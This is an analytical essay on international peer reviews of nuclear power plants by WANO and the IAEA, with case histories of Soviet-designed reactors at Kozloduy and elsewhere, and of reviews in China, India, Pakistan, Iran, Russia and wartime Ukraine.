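Wahlström and colleagues, who were sympathetic to WANO's reviews, pointed out in 2003 that the reviewers had no explicit model of what makes a plant perform well, only unspoken ones. This let the team look at a plant without a fixed theory, but made it hard to say what should count as an observation. A reviewer who believes that accidents begin with untidy work will look for untidiness, while one who blames overworked supervisors will look at staffing. A manager who asks why untidiness or staffing matters will get a better answer if the team can explain how it leads to an accident.

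Later research gives some support to the assumption that habits and attitudes matter. Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes, who worked for the NRC and INPO, compared a survey of staff at nearly all American nuclear plants with measures of the plants' safety performance. In *Exploring the Relationship between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (2014), they found that plants with better survey results tended to perform better at the time, though the strength of the link varied by measure. This correlation could also arise because staff at a smoothly running plant think well of its culture. The study did not test whether peer reviews improve safety culture or performance.

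Some reviewers' cultural bias comes partly from these unspoken models. Wahlström and colleagues thought reviewers should explain the reasoning behind their views so the rest of the team could examine it. They also warned reviewers not to give way without good explanations and evidence, since a team that drops every disputed point to avoid conflict could miss something dangerous. WANO was aware of the problem and covered it in the training before each review.

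The host's attitude matters at least as much. Wahlström and colleagues observed that a plant may agree to a review because of mounting pressure, and that without real commitment the review "might be an empty exercise". So the pressure that Rees admired can make a plant accept reviewers without making anyone there want to learn from them. WANO tried to secure that commitment by treating the plant manager as its customer. This probably helps with a manager who wants to improve, but it would have been a poor approach to Philadelphia Electric, where the top executives were a large part of the problem.

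Reviewers often tell a plant things it already knows, but this can still help. Wahlström and colleagues noted that organisations tend to understand their own strengths and weaknesses but find it hard to push forcefully enough for improvement. A maintenance manager who has asked for more staff for years may get them when a foreign team makes the same point to the chief executive.

Findings recur from one review to the next, which suggests that this doesn't always work. Besides the pressure of more urgent work, Wahlström and colleagues offered two explanations. A finding may be too abstract for people to connect with their everyday tasks, or it may reflect a dilemma with no satisfactory solution. For instance, reviewers may report the same backlog every few years at a plant that wants both shorter shutdowns and more thorough maintenance. WANO's staff confirmed that findings recurred but had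 no clear view of how best to prevent it.

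## Case histories: Soviet and eastern European plants

Plants in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe often couldn't afford to follow reviewers' advice, unlike the American companies that resisted INPO. The Soviet government had also been reluctant to cooperate with the IAEA before 1986.

### How the Soviet Union opened its plants

Chernobyl changed the Soviet government's attitude within weeks. According to Washington, the first foreign experts the government invited to assess the damage were Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and the agency's director of nuclear safety. The government also chose to explain the accident to other countries at the IAEA. In Vienna in late August 1986, Valery Legasov, a deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow, described the accident and the official response in detail. According to *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around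 the World*, a survey from the mid-1990s, Legasov said the Soviet Union wanted international cooperation to make its plants safer.

The government remained committed to nuclear power despite this openness. The IAEA noted in 1988 that the Soviet Union and its allies had reaffirmed their plans for extensive nuclear programmes, and Washington adds that they intended only modest changes to their Chernobyl-type reactors. Foreign visitors could help make those plans acceptable, so the invitations were weak evidence that anyone intended to pay for major repairs.

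The Soviet Union's first OSART mission, in 1988, most likely went to Rovno (now Rivne) in Ukraine. In *The Annual Report for 1988* (1989), the IAEA counted the mission among six that year and noted that its yearly survey of reactor operation had included Soviet data for the first time. If the mission did go to Rovno, the Soviet Union started with one of its more presentable plants, since the reactors there were of newer designs than the ones that later alarmed reviewers.

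Hungary was the first of the Soviet Union's European allies to ask for a mission, and the Paks plant hosted it in 1988. Czechoslovakia was preparing for one in 1989. In April and May 1990, another IAEA team spent almost three weeks at Temelín, a Czech plant still under construction. The team's report, *Pre-Operational Safety of Nuclear Installations* (1990), is now public.

WANO began with staff exchanges. By 1991, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Soviet-Designed Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), every Soviet and eastern European nuclear plant had sent staff to see how a Western one worked. Western staff made return visits. Nobody had to write findings on these trips, which made them easier to accept than a review. They also let managers who knew only Soviet plants compare their own with Western ones. But Zack Pate told the NRC that the Moscow region had "got off to a slow start"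 with WANO's training seminars before catching up.

### The RBMK and the VVER

Soviet power reactors came in two main families. In both, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Slow neutrons do this more readily than fast ones, so both families need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down.

In a VVER, as in most Western reactors, water cools the fuel and acts as the moderator. If the water escapes, the chain reaction slows. The RBMK, the type at Chernobyl, uses graphite as its moderator and water mainly as a coolant. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so losing it leaves more of them to split atoms. The graphite still slows these neutrons down, and the power rises. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, and it caused the surge that destroyed Chernobyl's unit 4. The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote in 1997 that experts generally considered the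 later modifications adequate to prevent a similar surge. *The Limits of Conditionality* (Van Oudenaren 2001), a study of Western efforts to make Soviet-built plants safer, reports that Western experts still thought engineers could reduce the flaw but never remove it.

The RBMK could also produce plutonium for weapons, so the Soviet Union never exported it to eastern Europe. Reviewers there dealt with VVERs and worried most about the first standard model, the VVER-440/230 (V230), which Soviet engineers had developed by 1970.

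If a large cooling pipe burst in a Western reactor, a thick containment building would hold in the steam and radioactive material. The V230 had only a set of poorly sealed rooms, which could withstand the rupture of one four-inch pipe. After a bigger break, nine large valves would open and vent the steam directly into the atmosphere. The reactor also lacked the kind of emergency cooling systems that Western regulators required.

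Reviewers also worried about the steel vessel around the core. Neutrons gradually make steel brittle, and a brittle vessel might crack if operators had to pump cold water into it during an emergency. No safety system can control the accident that would follow. Impurities such as phosphorus make the embrittlement worse. The Laka Foundation, a Dutch group critical of nuclear power, cites French government experts who found that the steel in these early vessels had four times as much phosphorus as France would accept. Plants can restore much of the steel's toughness by annealing the vessel, which means heating it for several days.

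The V230 also had strengths. Its six cooling loops held a large volume of water, which made it more forgiving than Western designs in some respects, and workers reportedly received lower radiation doses than at many Western plants. Later VVERs were considerably better, and the largest model, the VVER-1000, has a full containment. Finland had built two second-generation VVERs at Loviisa with containments and Western controls.

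In September 1990 the IAEA began a special programme on the V230, at the request of countries that operated it. Teams of about 15 experts spent three weeks at each site and examined both the design and how people ran the plant, which made these missions broader than an OSART. In February 1991, 32 foreign and international experts reviewed the design with 25 Soviet specialists. They found too few backup systems, and those that existed were often too similar or too close together, so one fire or fault could disable several at once. The IAEA eventually grouped about 1,300 specific safety points into some 100 issues.

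Reviews were cheap compared with repairs, but they were still short of money. The IAEA estimated the programme's cost for 1991 and 1992 at $3 million and relied on voluntary contributions. By January 1991 the Netherlands had given $175,000. Spain had promised $300,000, on condition that the money was spent on Spanish experts and equipment.

### What reviewers found at Kozloduy

Bulgaria completed four V230s at Kozloduy, on the Danube, between 1974 and 1982. They supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Bulgaria* notes that when the country began building reactors, it had no safety regulator of its own and relied on Soviet standards.

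IAEA teams found serious problems at Kozloduy in 1990. According to INSP's *Kozloduy Operating History*, an account from a US government assistance programme, one incident had contaminated groundwater at the site, and 217 workers had received excessive radiation doses over the plant's lifetime. Another team concluded that the plant lacked a sufficient margin against earthquakes. Conditions reportedly got worse in the spring of 1991, when Russian technicians left over a wage dispute.

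The main review came in June 1991. *The extrabudgetary project on the safety of WWER-440/230 plants* (1991), an IAEA report to its member states, lists the team's main concerns (WWER is another spelling of VVER). Equipment important for safety was in poor condition, and the plant was inadequately equipped to deal with accidents. Operators had too little training and poor emergency procedures. There were serious fire hazards, and the team saw "a general lack of safety culture". Bulgaria had also done very little analysis of how accidents might unfold, partly because it lacked the resources.

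Bulgaria could fix some of these weaknesses fairly cheaply, by clearing away fire hazards and writing better procedures, but new safety systems would cost a great deal. The team also told the plant to find and seal the main leaks in the rooms around the reactors and not to postpone the annealing planned for that autumn.

At Kozloduy, at least, fear of publicity did not stop the reviewers from being blunt. The IAEA told the Bulgarian government that it would be "imprudent" to keep running the four reactors, which was about as close as an adviser could come to ordering a shutdown. The warning was also much more public than usual. On 9 July Blix convened a meeting about the plant with Bulgaria, seven other governments, the European Commission, the World Bank and WANO. By mid-September the findings were in a document for general distribution.

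Bulgaria had some reason to welcome the harsh verdict. It needed foreign money for repairs, and an international team's finding that the plant was dangerous helped its case in Brussels much more than polite praise for the plant's progress would have.

### What Bulgaria did, and who paid

The Bulgarian government accepted the conclusions but said that closing all four reactors at once would have severe economic and social consequences. Units 3 and 4 were already shut for scheduled work. The government and the IAEA agreed that Bulgaria would restart those two first and then shut units 1 and 2 for repairs. Unit 4 restarted in August and unit 3 in November. Bulgaria shut unit 1 in September and unit 2 in November.

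For several months after the warning, Bulgaria kept running the two oldest reactors, units 1 and 2. Nuclear Engineering International's *Kozloduy* explains that these had two separate sets of safety equipment, while units 3 and 4 had three. The plan was a compromise between safety and electricity supply, though it made sense as a way to avoid shortages, especially since a lack of staff and maintenance work kept the newer unit 5 out of service for much of 1991.

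Bulgaria replaced the plant's management twice in 1991 to try to improve working habits. The European Commission agreed to finance and supervise an action plan based on a WANO proposal. The plan covered urgent "housekeeping", common design problems, a partnership with the French plant at Bugey and a stronger Bulgarian regulator. Germany donated spare parts from a closed plant of the same type. Units 1 and 2 returned to service in late 1992, after a Bulgarian commission and a group of foreign regulators inspected them.

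The European Community's aid programme for the region, PHARE, committed 11.5 million ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro) in 1991. In June 1993 Bulgaria became the first country to receive a grant from the Nuclear Safety Account, a fund that rich countries had set up at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD). Van Oudenaren reports the final cost of the short-term repairs, as calculated by NEK, the state company that ran Kozloduy.

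| Who paid for the short-term repairs to units 1–4 | Million ECU |
|---|---|
| NEK | 57.8 |
| PHARE | 30.0 |
| EBRD Nuclear Safety Account | 24.0 |
| Other international sources | 13.3 |
| Total | 125.1 |

Foreign donors therefore paid a little more than half. In return for the EBRD grant, Bulgaria promised to close units 1 and 2 by the end of 1997 and units 3 and 4 by the end of 1998, as part of a wider plan to reduce demand for electricity and find other supplies.

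It kept neither promise. Van Oudenaren points out that NEK became less willing to close the reactors as it put more of its own money into them. The donors had wanted the repairs to make the reactors safer for their last few years, but they also gave the owner more reason to keep the reactors running. By mid-1995, after a change of government, officials were talking about running units 1 and 2 until 2004 and units 3 and 4 until 2010 or later.

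The dispute peaked in October 1995, when Bulgaria wanted to restart unit 1 after routine maintenance. Ambassadors of the G7 countries formally asked Bulgaria not to restart it without extensive further tests. Bulgarian officials replied that their own institutes and Gidropress, the Russian designer, had already tested the vessel thoroughly. One Bulgarian commentator called the 1993 agreement "an act of national nihilism". The head of Bulgaria's atomic energy committee said nobody was entitled to set a deadline for the reactor.

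The officials objected partly out of pride, but they also had a reasonable argument that if a reactor's safety depends on its condition, a closing date diplomats negotiated several years earlier is a poor guide to whether it is safe. Their case was weakened because the evidence on the reactor's condition came from Bulgarian bodies and the reactor's designer, who all had an interest in keeping it running.

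### From critics to character witnesses

By the late 1990s Bulgaria was using reviews to defend the plant. After a three-week inspection, an IAEA team leader told the government that the experts were impressed by the improvements. Yordan Kostadinov, the plant's deputy manager for safety, hoped the mission would be a turning point in western Europe's attitude, according to Nuclear Engineering International. He also said the experts had acknowledged that the four older reactors could run safely, but this is the plant's account of their verdict, and he had an obvious reason to put it favourably.

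In 2002 the government asked the IAEA to review units 3 and 4 again, to conclude more than a decade of upgrades. The managers estimated that safety improvements would cost more than €700 million between 1991 and 2006 (IAEA, 2002). The short-term repairs had cost less than a fifth of that.

The European Union still insisted on closure. Bulgaria shut units 1 and 2 at the end of 2002 and units 3 and 4 at the end of 2006, just before joining. World Nuclear News' *EU accession brings early reactor closures* reports that Bulgaria's energy minister, Rumen Ovcharov, wanted double the promised compensation unless the country could reopen the reactors.

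The reviews therefore don't deserve much credit for the closures. Bulgaria closed the reactors after years of improvement, when its membership of the EU depended on it. If the IAEA's warning in 1991 had been decisive, Bulgaria would have closed them then, when they were in their worst condition.

More recently, an OSART team praised the "excellent condition" of Kozloduy's equipment, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *IAEA inspects Kozloduy nuclear power plant*. This is encouraging, but only the two VVER-1000s remained by then, so the finding can't be compared directly with what reviewers saw in 1991.

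### Other plants with the same reactor

Several countries ran V230 reactors, and IAEA teams visited all of the plants in 1990, 1991 or soon afterwards. What happened to the plants next varied greatly from country to country, which suggests that the reviews did not mainly determine the outcomes.

| V230 reactors | Nuclear share of the country's electricity in 1988 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Greifswald 1–4, East Germany | 10% | Closed in 1990 |
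| Bohunice 1–2, Czechoslovakia | 27% | Upgraded, then closed when Slovakia joined the EU or soon afterwards |
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | 36% | Upgraded, then closed in 2002 and 2006 |
| Kola 1–2 and Novovoronezh 3–4, Soviet Union | 13% | Upgraded and kept in service |
| Armenia 1–2, Soviet Union | 13% | Shut in 1989; unit 2 restarted in 1995 |

Greifswald closed in 1990, the year East and West Germany united. An IAEA team had visited, but its advice was probably a minor influence because so much else was happening. East Germany depended much less on nuclear power than Bulgaria did, and it was joining a rich country with its own electricity industry and a strong regulator. The united Germany could also afford to give Greifswald's spare parts to Kozloduy in Bulgaria, where they helped keep the same type of reactor running.

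The team that visited Bohunice in April 1991 was much less worried than the one at Kozloduy. Bohunice's owners had already improved significantly on the original design, although the team still wanted better emergency procedures and more physical separation between safety systems. The reviewers could evidently distinguish between two plants with the same type of reactor. This is an important point in their favour, because Western governments tended to treat all V230s as a single class to close.

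The EBRD offered to help Slovakia finish two newer reactors if it closed the older pair at Bohunice and raised electricity prices by about a third. Slovakia found the terms too expensive. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the Czech Republic offered to complete the reactors instead, with financial help from Russia.

Armenia's plant shut down after the earthquake of December 1988. The earthquake had not damaged it, but another was likely in the region. Armenia then ran desperately short of energy and in 1993 asked the IAEA to help restart the plant. Engineers had to show that the ground under the plant was stable, work out how strong an earthquake the plant should be able to withstand, and check whether its buildings and equipment met that standard. *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World* reports encouraging results on the ground and the earthquake estimate, but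 not yet on the buildings and equipment. Unit 2 restarted in November 1995.

Critics could reasonably object that the IAEA's help made it easier to restart a reactor that should have stayed shut. But Armenia might well have restarted it anyway, and the IAEA could improve the work even though it had no power to delay the decision. The agency also helped strengthen Armenia's regulator, which would remain long after the visiting experts left.

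### Paks and the limits of a private review

Paks was a much easier plant for WANO to start with. Its four reactors, second-generation VVERs that started up between 1982 and 1987, lacked some Western safety features but had a better design than the V230. Hungary was also willing to host reviewers. After its first OSART mission and WANO's 1992 pilot review, it hosted OSART missions in 2001 and 2014 and another since, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Paks safety review completed*.

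The plant also took part in an IAEA research project on earthquakes. The project's plan included shaking the plant with explosions or vibration machines to see how well engineers' calculations matched its real behaviour. Operators who agree to such a test probably want to know whether the calculations are right.

But Paks was so willing to be reviewed that it is a poor test of whether peer review can change a reluctant host. The findings of the 1992 review are private, so outsiders can't see how the plant responded to them. Repeated review also doesn't guarantee safety, since Paks had a serious accident in 2003 that damaged fuel. Hungary entered the EU in 2004 without having to close any of its reactors, but their better design explains this at least as well as WANO's advice does.

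### Why repairs took longer than access

Once Soviet leaders wanted foreign visitors, access took only a few years. The Soviet Union hosted an OSART mission within three years of Chernobyl, and by September 1991 IAEA teams that investigate past incidents had visited every V230 plant. Karel Wagner, who chaired the Czech atomic energy commission in the early 1990s, asked the West to "help us to help ourselves." An owner gives up little by opening a plant, particularly if the visitors bring expertise and may bring money.

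Cheaper improvements also came fairly soon. By the mid-1990s the V230 plants were tidier and in better condition, had improved their radiation protection and were writing better procedures. Bohunice, Kola and Novovoronezh had dealt with most of the IAEA's recommendations on maintenance and testing. The plants had also sealed leaks in the rooms around their reactors, cutting the leak rate about tenfold. The reduction is unusually good evidence that the reviews mattered, because it is measurable and the reviewers had singled out that weakness. Western money and partner plants also helped, but the reviewers had identified what to fix first.

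New emergency cooling equipment and control systems took longer. Many were still only plans in the mid-1990s, and the V230s continued to need work on their emergency cooling. In several countries customers often did not pay for their electricity, so plants struggled to buy fuel and spare parts, let alone new safety systems. Some Western suppliers also hesitated to install safety equipment where the law did not protect them from claims after an accident, and reviewers could not fix either the unpaid bills or the gaps in the law.

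New regulators probably made the improvements more durable, although how much is hard to measure. In Bulgaria, western European regulators helped set up a licensing inspectorate. A local inspector can come back every month and refuse to let a plant restart, whereas a visiting team can find a missing procedure but leaves after three weeks.

Neither reviewers nor donors had enough influence to get reactors closed, but the EU could make closure a condition of membership. World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession* lists eight reactors that the EU required candidate countries to close: four at Kozloduy, two at Bohunice and both RBMKs at Ignalina in Lithuania. Ignalina supplied about 80% of Lithuania's electricity, but EU membership was a large enough reward for Lithuania to close it anyway. Russia had also accepted EBRD grants with safety conditions in 1993, but soon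 broke its commitments. It had no prospect of EU membership to lose, and the grants were too small compared with its needs to give donors much influence.

Van Oudenaren thinks the upgrades Western donors pressed for may have prevented another disaster like Chernobyl, but admits this can't be proved. If they did, the reviews deserve part of the credit, since donors used them to decide what to repair. The IAEA brought governments and lenders together for a meeting within weeks of its team's visit to Kozloduy.

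## Case histories: China, India, Pakistan, Iran, and Russia and Ukraine at war

Most of the eastern European reviews took place as the Cold War was ending, when the hosts wanted aid from the reviewers' governments and often hoped to join the European Union. Cooperation is harder when governments distrust each other and expect that to continue. China, India, Pakistan and Iran have hosted international teams despite serious disputes with other countries, and Russia has continued to host them since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

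### Choosing a WANO centre

WANO organises its reviews through regional centres. When Zack Pate described the system to the NRC in May 2002, it had four, in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, and a coordinating centre in London. Most members of a review team usually came from the host's own centre, so an operator that chose a centre also chose most of its reviewers.

Many operators chose their WANO regional center by reactor technology. Romania had a Canadian reactor and joined Atlanta to stay close to the Canadians. Slovenia joined Atlanta because its plant came from the American company Westinghouse. China belonged to Paris because its Daya Bay plant used French technology. It also belonged to Tokyo, as did nearly every other Asian country that ran reactors. All of Moscow's operating members had Russian-designed reactors. They included Finland, which had never belonged to the Soviet bloc.

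Engineers who run similar equipment have a lot to discuss, whatever their governments think of each other. But the Soviet Union had sold reactors mainly to its allies, so for the Moscow centre, grouping operators by technology came close to grouping them by politics. Pate admitted that centres sometimes put only their own people on a review team, and he wanted the London office to discourage this.

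### China as host and reviewer

China invited IAEA teams to Qinshan and Daya Bay, its first two nuclear power stations, around 1990, while both were still under construction. As the Chinese industry grew, WANO opened offices in Hong Kong and later Shanghai. According to Alexey Kovynev in Nuclear Engineering International, it opened the Hong Kong office in September 2012 for the specialists who review reactors shortly before they start up, because it expected most of the world's new reactors to be in that region. World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026) reports that Shanghai will also host WANO's next general meeting, in 2028, and that the China National Nuclear Corporation will organise it.

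A 17-day IAEA mission to San'ao, a new plant that had not yet begun commercial operation, ended on 26 June 2025. The IAEA (2025) announced that the operator had demonstrated a commitment to safety, but it makes similar statements about most hosts. A copy of the IAEA calendar from August 2025 has no report on San'ao, though it was too early to expect one.

The IAEA was more specific about China's regulator, which it reviewed a few weeks later through an Integrated Regulatory Review Service mission. In these missions, foreign regulators examine a national authority instead of a plant. Mark Foy, a former head of the British nuclear regulator, led the team (IAEA, 2025). According to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*, the team praised China's progress but warned that the regulator's staffing had to keep up with a fast-growing industry.

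It was useful to make this criticism in public, because a regulator can't easily tell its own government that it needs more staff. China could also accept it fairly comfortably, since the staff shortage is partly a result of the industry's success. WANO's findings at Chinese plants are private, so the public evidence that China lets reviewers in is much stronger than the public evidence that they are frank about what they see.

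The team that examined the regulator had 20 outside experts from 17 countries. Nuclear Engineering International lists Americans, Russians and Pakistanis among them. So American and Russian officials were working on the same review in Beijing more than three years after Russia invaded Ukraine.

China also supplies reviewers. World Nuclear News lists Chinese and American experts on the team at Shin Kori 2 in November 2026, and a Chinese expert had helped to review a Russian plant the year before. In less than two years, Chinese specialists had examined plants in South Korea, an American ally, and in Russia, which was under heavy American sanctions. China could benefit from both visits because reviewers take ideas home.

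### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In May 2002, while Pate was briefing the NRC, their armies were facing each other across the border. Yet operators from both countries belonged to the same two WANO centres, Atlanta and Tokyo. Each centre could find reviewers in many other countries, so Indian and Pakistani engineers did not have to inspect each other's reactors. A large membership lets two enemies take part in the same programme without dealing directly with each other.

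The NRC had been less willing to work with India. Its chairman, Richard Meserve, told Pate that the US government had approached the agency about resuming its nuclear safety dialogue with India, and acknowledged that WANO had been in contact with the Indian programme while the NRC had not. India's operator, meanwhile, belonged to WANO's Atlanta centre, which was in the same building as INPO, the American industry's own safety organisation.

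Meserve asked which areas of cooperation would be most useful. Pate had no specific suggestions, but said the head of India's nuclear power company sat on WANO's Governing Board and chaired the board of its Tokyo centre. The chairman and other Indians Pate had met through peer reviews had given him the impression of "a real desire for openness". This was a friendly judgement of colleagues and is little evidence of the condition of Indian reactors. But WANO, a private association, had kept up contacts that the American regulator could consult when its government wanted to talk to India again.

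India's government invited foreign reviewers later than its nuclear operator did. The country's first OSART mission, in 2012, reviewed units 3 and 4 of the Rajasthan plant. By then India had agreed to separate its civil reactors from its weapons programme and place them under IAEA safeguards, which probably made a visit less awkward. Pakistan, which like India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, hosted its first mission in 1985, so being outside the treaty did not prevent India from inviting one earlier.

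### Iran

Iran joined WANO in March 2002, while it was building the Bushehr plant with Russian help. Two months earlier, President George W. Bush had called Iran part of an "axis of evil". WANO's chairman at the time, an American, defended Iran's membership before an American regulator.

Pate told the NRC that WANO had played no part in Iran's decision to build the plant or its choice of technology. WANO's policy was that if a country built a plant to supply the public with electricity, and not to make weapons, WANO wanted to help it run the plant safely. Iran joined the Moscow centre, whose members knew the reactor type.

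WANO based membership on the plant rather than on the country's other activities. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment site at Natanz. Under WANO's policy this would not have disqualified Bushehr, which was still a power station. Critics could reasonably object that membership made Iran's nuclear programme look more respectable. But the case for admitting a country is strongest when refusing wouldn't stop the plant, and Russia was going to finish the reactor whether or not WANO approved. People in neighbouring countries would be safer if the reactor's operators had learned from others.

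Bushehr hosted an OSART mission in 2018, the year the United States withdrew from the international agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. As of May 2022, the IAEA had listed no follow-up visit, and WANO's findings are private, so the public record does not show whether the reviews have made the plant safer. Iran has also supplied at least one reviewer, who went to Novovoronezh in Russia in January 2025.

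### Russia and its neighbours before 2022

Russia still hosted OSART missions after annexing Crimea in 2014. In November 2015 a 15-member team, with experts and observers from 13 countries, reviewed unit 5 at Novovoronezh, according to the IAEA, and the report is public. In 2017 another team visited the Leningrad plant, which still ran Chernobyl-type reactors. The IAEA announced that a follow-up team later found the plant had strengthened its operational safety in response to the review. Before the invasion of Ukraine, Russian and American experts also served together on a mission to the new Belarusian plant, according to the state news agency BelTA.

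Ukraine was already moving away from WANO's Moscow centre before Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. In February 2017 the Paris and Moscow centres jointly reviewed the Rovno plant, the first time two centres had done this. In October 2019 the state operator, Energoatom, signed an agreement to have the Paris centre carry out all its reviews from 2022. World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* reports that the chairmen of both centres also signed it. The separation was planned and apparently amicable.

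### WANO after the invasion

On 31 March 2022 WANO's board agreed to transfer Energoatom and all its plants to the Paris centre immediately. The transfer, announced in *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022), included Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces had held since early March. The Paris centre became responsible for a six-reactor plant that its reviewers could not safely reach.

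The closed Chernobyl plant is a separate member of WANO, and it left the Moscow Centre in July. Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022) explains that Russian troops had seized the site, which made it impossible to stay in the Moscow Centre. The management's "last argument" for leaving was that the centre had not condemned Russia's actions.

Besides seeking a transfer, Energoatom asked WANO's leaders to help stop Russia. Its head, Petro Kotin, told the Paris centre's board that Russia was committing nuclear terrorism, according to Ukrinform's *Energoatom asks world nuclear community to stop Russia’s nuclear terrorism*. In October 2022 WANO's governors called for "every effort" to prevent interference with the operators at Zaporizhzhia and resolved that no member plant should become isolated from the industry, as World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses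 unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia* reports. WANO kept its Moscow centre open, and the centre still reviews Russian plants.

There is a good safety argument for keeping Russia's operator in WANO, because its reactors would run anyway and expelling it would reduce outside scrutiny of them. But the Ukrainian complaint is hard to dismiss, because a regional centre that says nothing when its host country's army seizes a nuclear plant gives other members reason to doubt its independence. In the split, the Moscow centre also lost some of the members with the most reason to criticise Russian operators.

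Other operators may have moved as well. Finland belonged to the Moscow centre in 2002, but Satu Katajala, a former director of Finland's Loviisa plant, has headed the Paris centre since January 2024 (Fortum (2023) announced the appointment). According to Chornobyl NPP (2026), the Paris centre supported a seminar in March 2026 at Temelín in the Czech Republic, which also has Russian-designed reactors. These facts don't prove a change of membership, since centres regularly work with one another's members, but they suggest that central and northern European operators with Soviet-type reactors now have close ties with Paris.

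The Moscow centre still has plenty of work. In April 2026 it held a meeting at Novovoronezh on maintenance documents, with participants from Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus, according to Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair* (2026). India and China belonged to other centres in 2002, so the split has not cut Moscow off from the rest of the association.

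That summer, a 13-person team from the Moscow centre spent two weeks on the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating nuclear power plant in the Russian Arctic. World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* (2026) reports that Rosatom, the state nuclear company, said the team had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022, and that the plant's director said the findings put it level with Russia's best. The plant may have improved, or this team may have been less demanding than the last one. Outsiders can't tell which, because WANO keeps its reviews confidential. Rosatom also hopes to export floating plants, so it has a commercial reason to advertise a good result.

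### The mission to Novovoronezh

The IAEA provides somewhat better evidence about Russian plants, because it publishes its own account of each mission. From 13 to 30 January 2025, an OSART team reviewed units 4 and 6 at the Novovoronezh plant, about 600 kilometres south of Moscow. Unit 6 is a modern reactor, while unit 4 is one of the old Soviet reactors that worried Western governments in the early 1990s.

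According to the IAEA (2025), the team had seven outside experts, from Belarus, Brazil, China, Iran and South Africa, along with four of the agency's own staff and a Russian observer. None of the outside experts came from western Europe or North America. Atom Media's *An OSART Mission Begins at Novovoronezh NPP*, a Rosatom press release, also lists Britain, France and Argentina among the team's countries. The most likely explanation is that Rosatom counted the nationalities of the IAEA staff, whom the agency listed separately.

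The IAEA has not explained how it chose the team. Western companies may have been unwilling to send people to Russia during the war, or Russia may have preferred other guests. The team was smaller than the one in 2015, and its outside experts came from only five countries. These included Belarus, which was Russia's ally in the war, and Iran, which had supplied Russia with drones. Experts from these countries may have been competent and honest, but a mixed team is supposed to include people who find the host's habits strange, and this one probably had fewer of them.

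The IAEA called the plant's staff knowledgeable and professional, and praised a display that shows control-room operators the risk of hydrogen igniting during a severe accident. It also suggested that the plant consider more consistently using its tools for preventing human error, improving maintenance, and getting better at spotting and reporting worn or defective equipment. These findings are ordinary, but the one about equipment matters because unit 4's reactor is so old.

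Rosatom presented the result more favourably. Atom Media's *IAEA experts reviewed the operational safety of Units 4 and 6* (2025) said that every area under review had "proved compliant" with IAEA standards. OSART missions do not award pass marks, but a reader could take this for one. Publicity did some good here because anyone could compare Rosatom's version with the IAEA's, which nobody can do for the floating plant.

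### Ukraine's plants during the war

Fighting has blocked reviews, though political hostility alone did not. In October 2022 WANO's chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, said the association would normally send a team to Zaporizhzhia at once, but could not until its people would be safe (World Nuclear News).

The IAEA has kept staff at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022. They are there to monitor the plant during the war, not to carry out a peer review, but their experience shows how much any visitor depends on whoever controls the site for prompt access to evidence. In May 2026 Russian representatives told them that a drone carrying explosives had fallen near unit 1 two days earlier without detonating. The Russians said they had already removed all the debris, so the team could not confirm the report. When the Russians reported a drone strike on unit 6 later that month, the team went there the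 next day and saw a hole in the wall. Bellona (2026), an environmental organisation that follows the Russian nuclear industry, describes both incidents.

Some of WANO's work continues in reduced form at the three plants Ukraine still controls. Energoatom says that South Ukraine, Rivne and Khmelnytskyi completed "WANO-style" self-evaluations at the end of 2025. It also planned to introduce WANO's enhanced performance monitoring in 2026, within the limits of martial law. Self-evaluation keeps staff familiar with the method, but it lacks the outside reviewers who make a peer review valuable.

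The politics around the IAEA have become harder too. In January 2026 Ukraine raised the question of suspending Russia from the agency's Board of Governors, accusing Russia of deliberately attacking the substations that supply Ukrainian nuclear plants with power (Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026)). In March the United States did not support a board resolution on the effects of Russian attacks on nuclear safety, according to another digest by Bellona (2026), which also reported that the IAEA was using more neutral language about Zaporizhzhia. The agency needs Russian cooperation to keep its staff at the plant, so it has a reason to choose its words carefully. Critics may see this as a concession to keep access, and they may well be right, but without access there would be no independent witnesses at the plant.

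### Why operating practice is easier to show

Operators in all these countries let foreigners watch how they run their plants. Governments have been much more guarded about cooperating on other kinds of nuclear safety. The safety of nuclear weapons is especially sensitive. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied American help to make Soviet, Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons less vulnerable to accidents and unauthorised use.

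Ding argues that rivals need more trust to share complex safety technology than to share simple technology. A rival can use a simple idea after hearing about it. In the early 1960s, for example, American officials let the Soviet Union know about coded locks that stop anyone from using a weapon without permission. More advanced safety devices are harder to share because much of the relevant knowledge is tacit, and engineers learn it by working together, not by reading instructions. Working together on a warhead's safety may also reveal how the warhead works, so the engineers need to trust each other first. American and Russian weapons scientists built that trust through joint work around the end of the Cold War, whereas the United States refused to share coded locks with China in the 1990s.

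Ding had only a few cases to work with, and trust between scientists isn't the only possible explanation for how they turned out. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States urgently wanted to stop Russian nuclear weapons and material from going missing. It had no comparable fear about China and was increasingly worried about Chinese spying.

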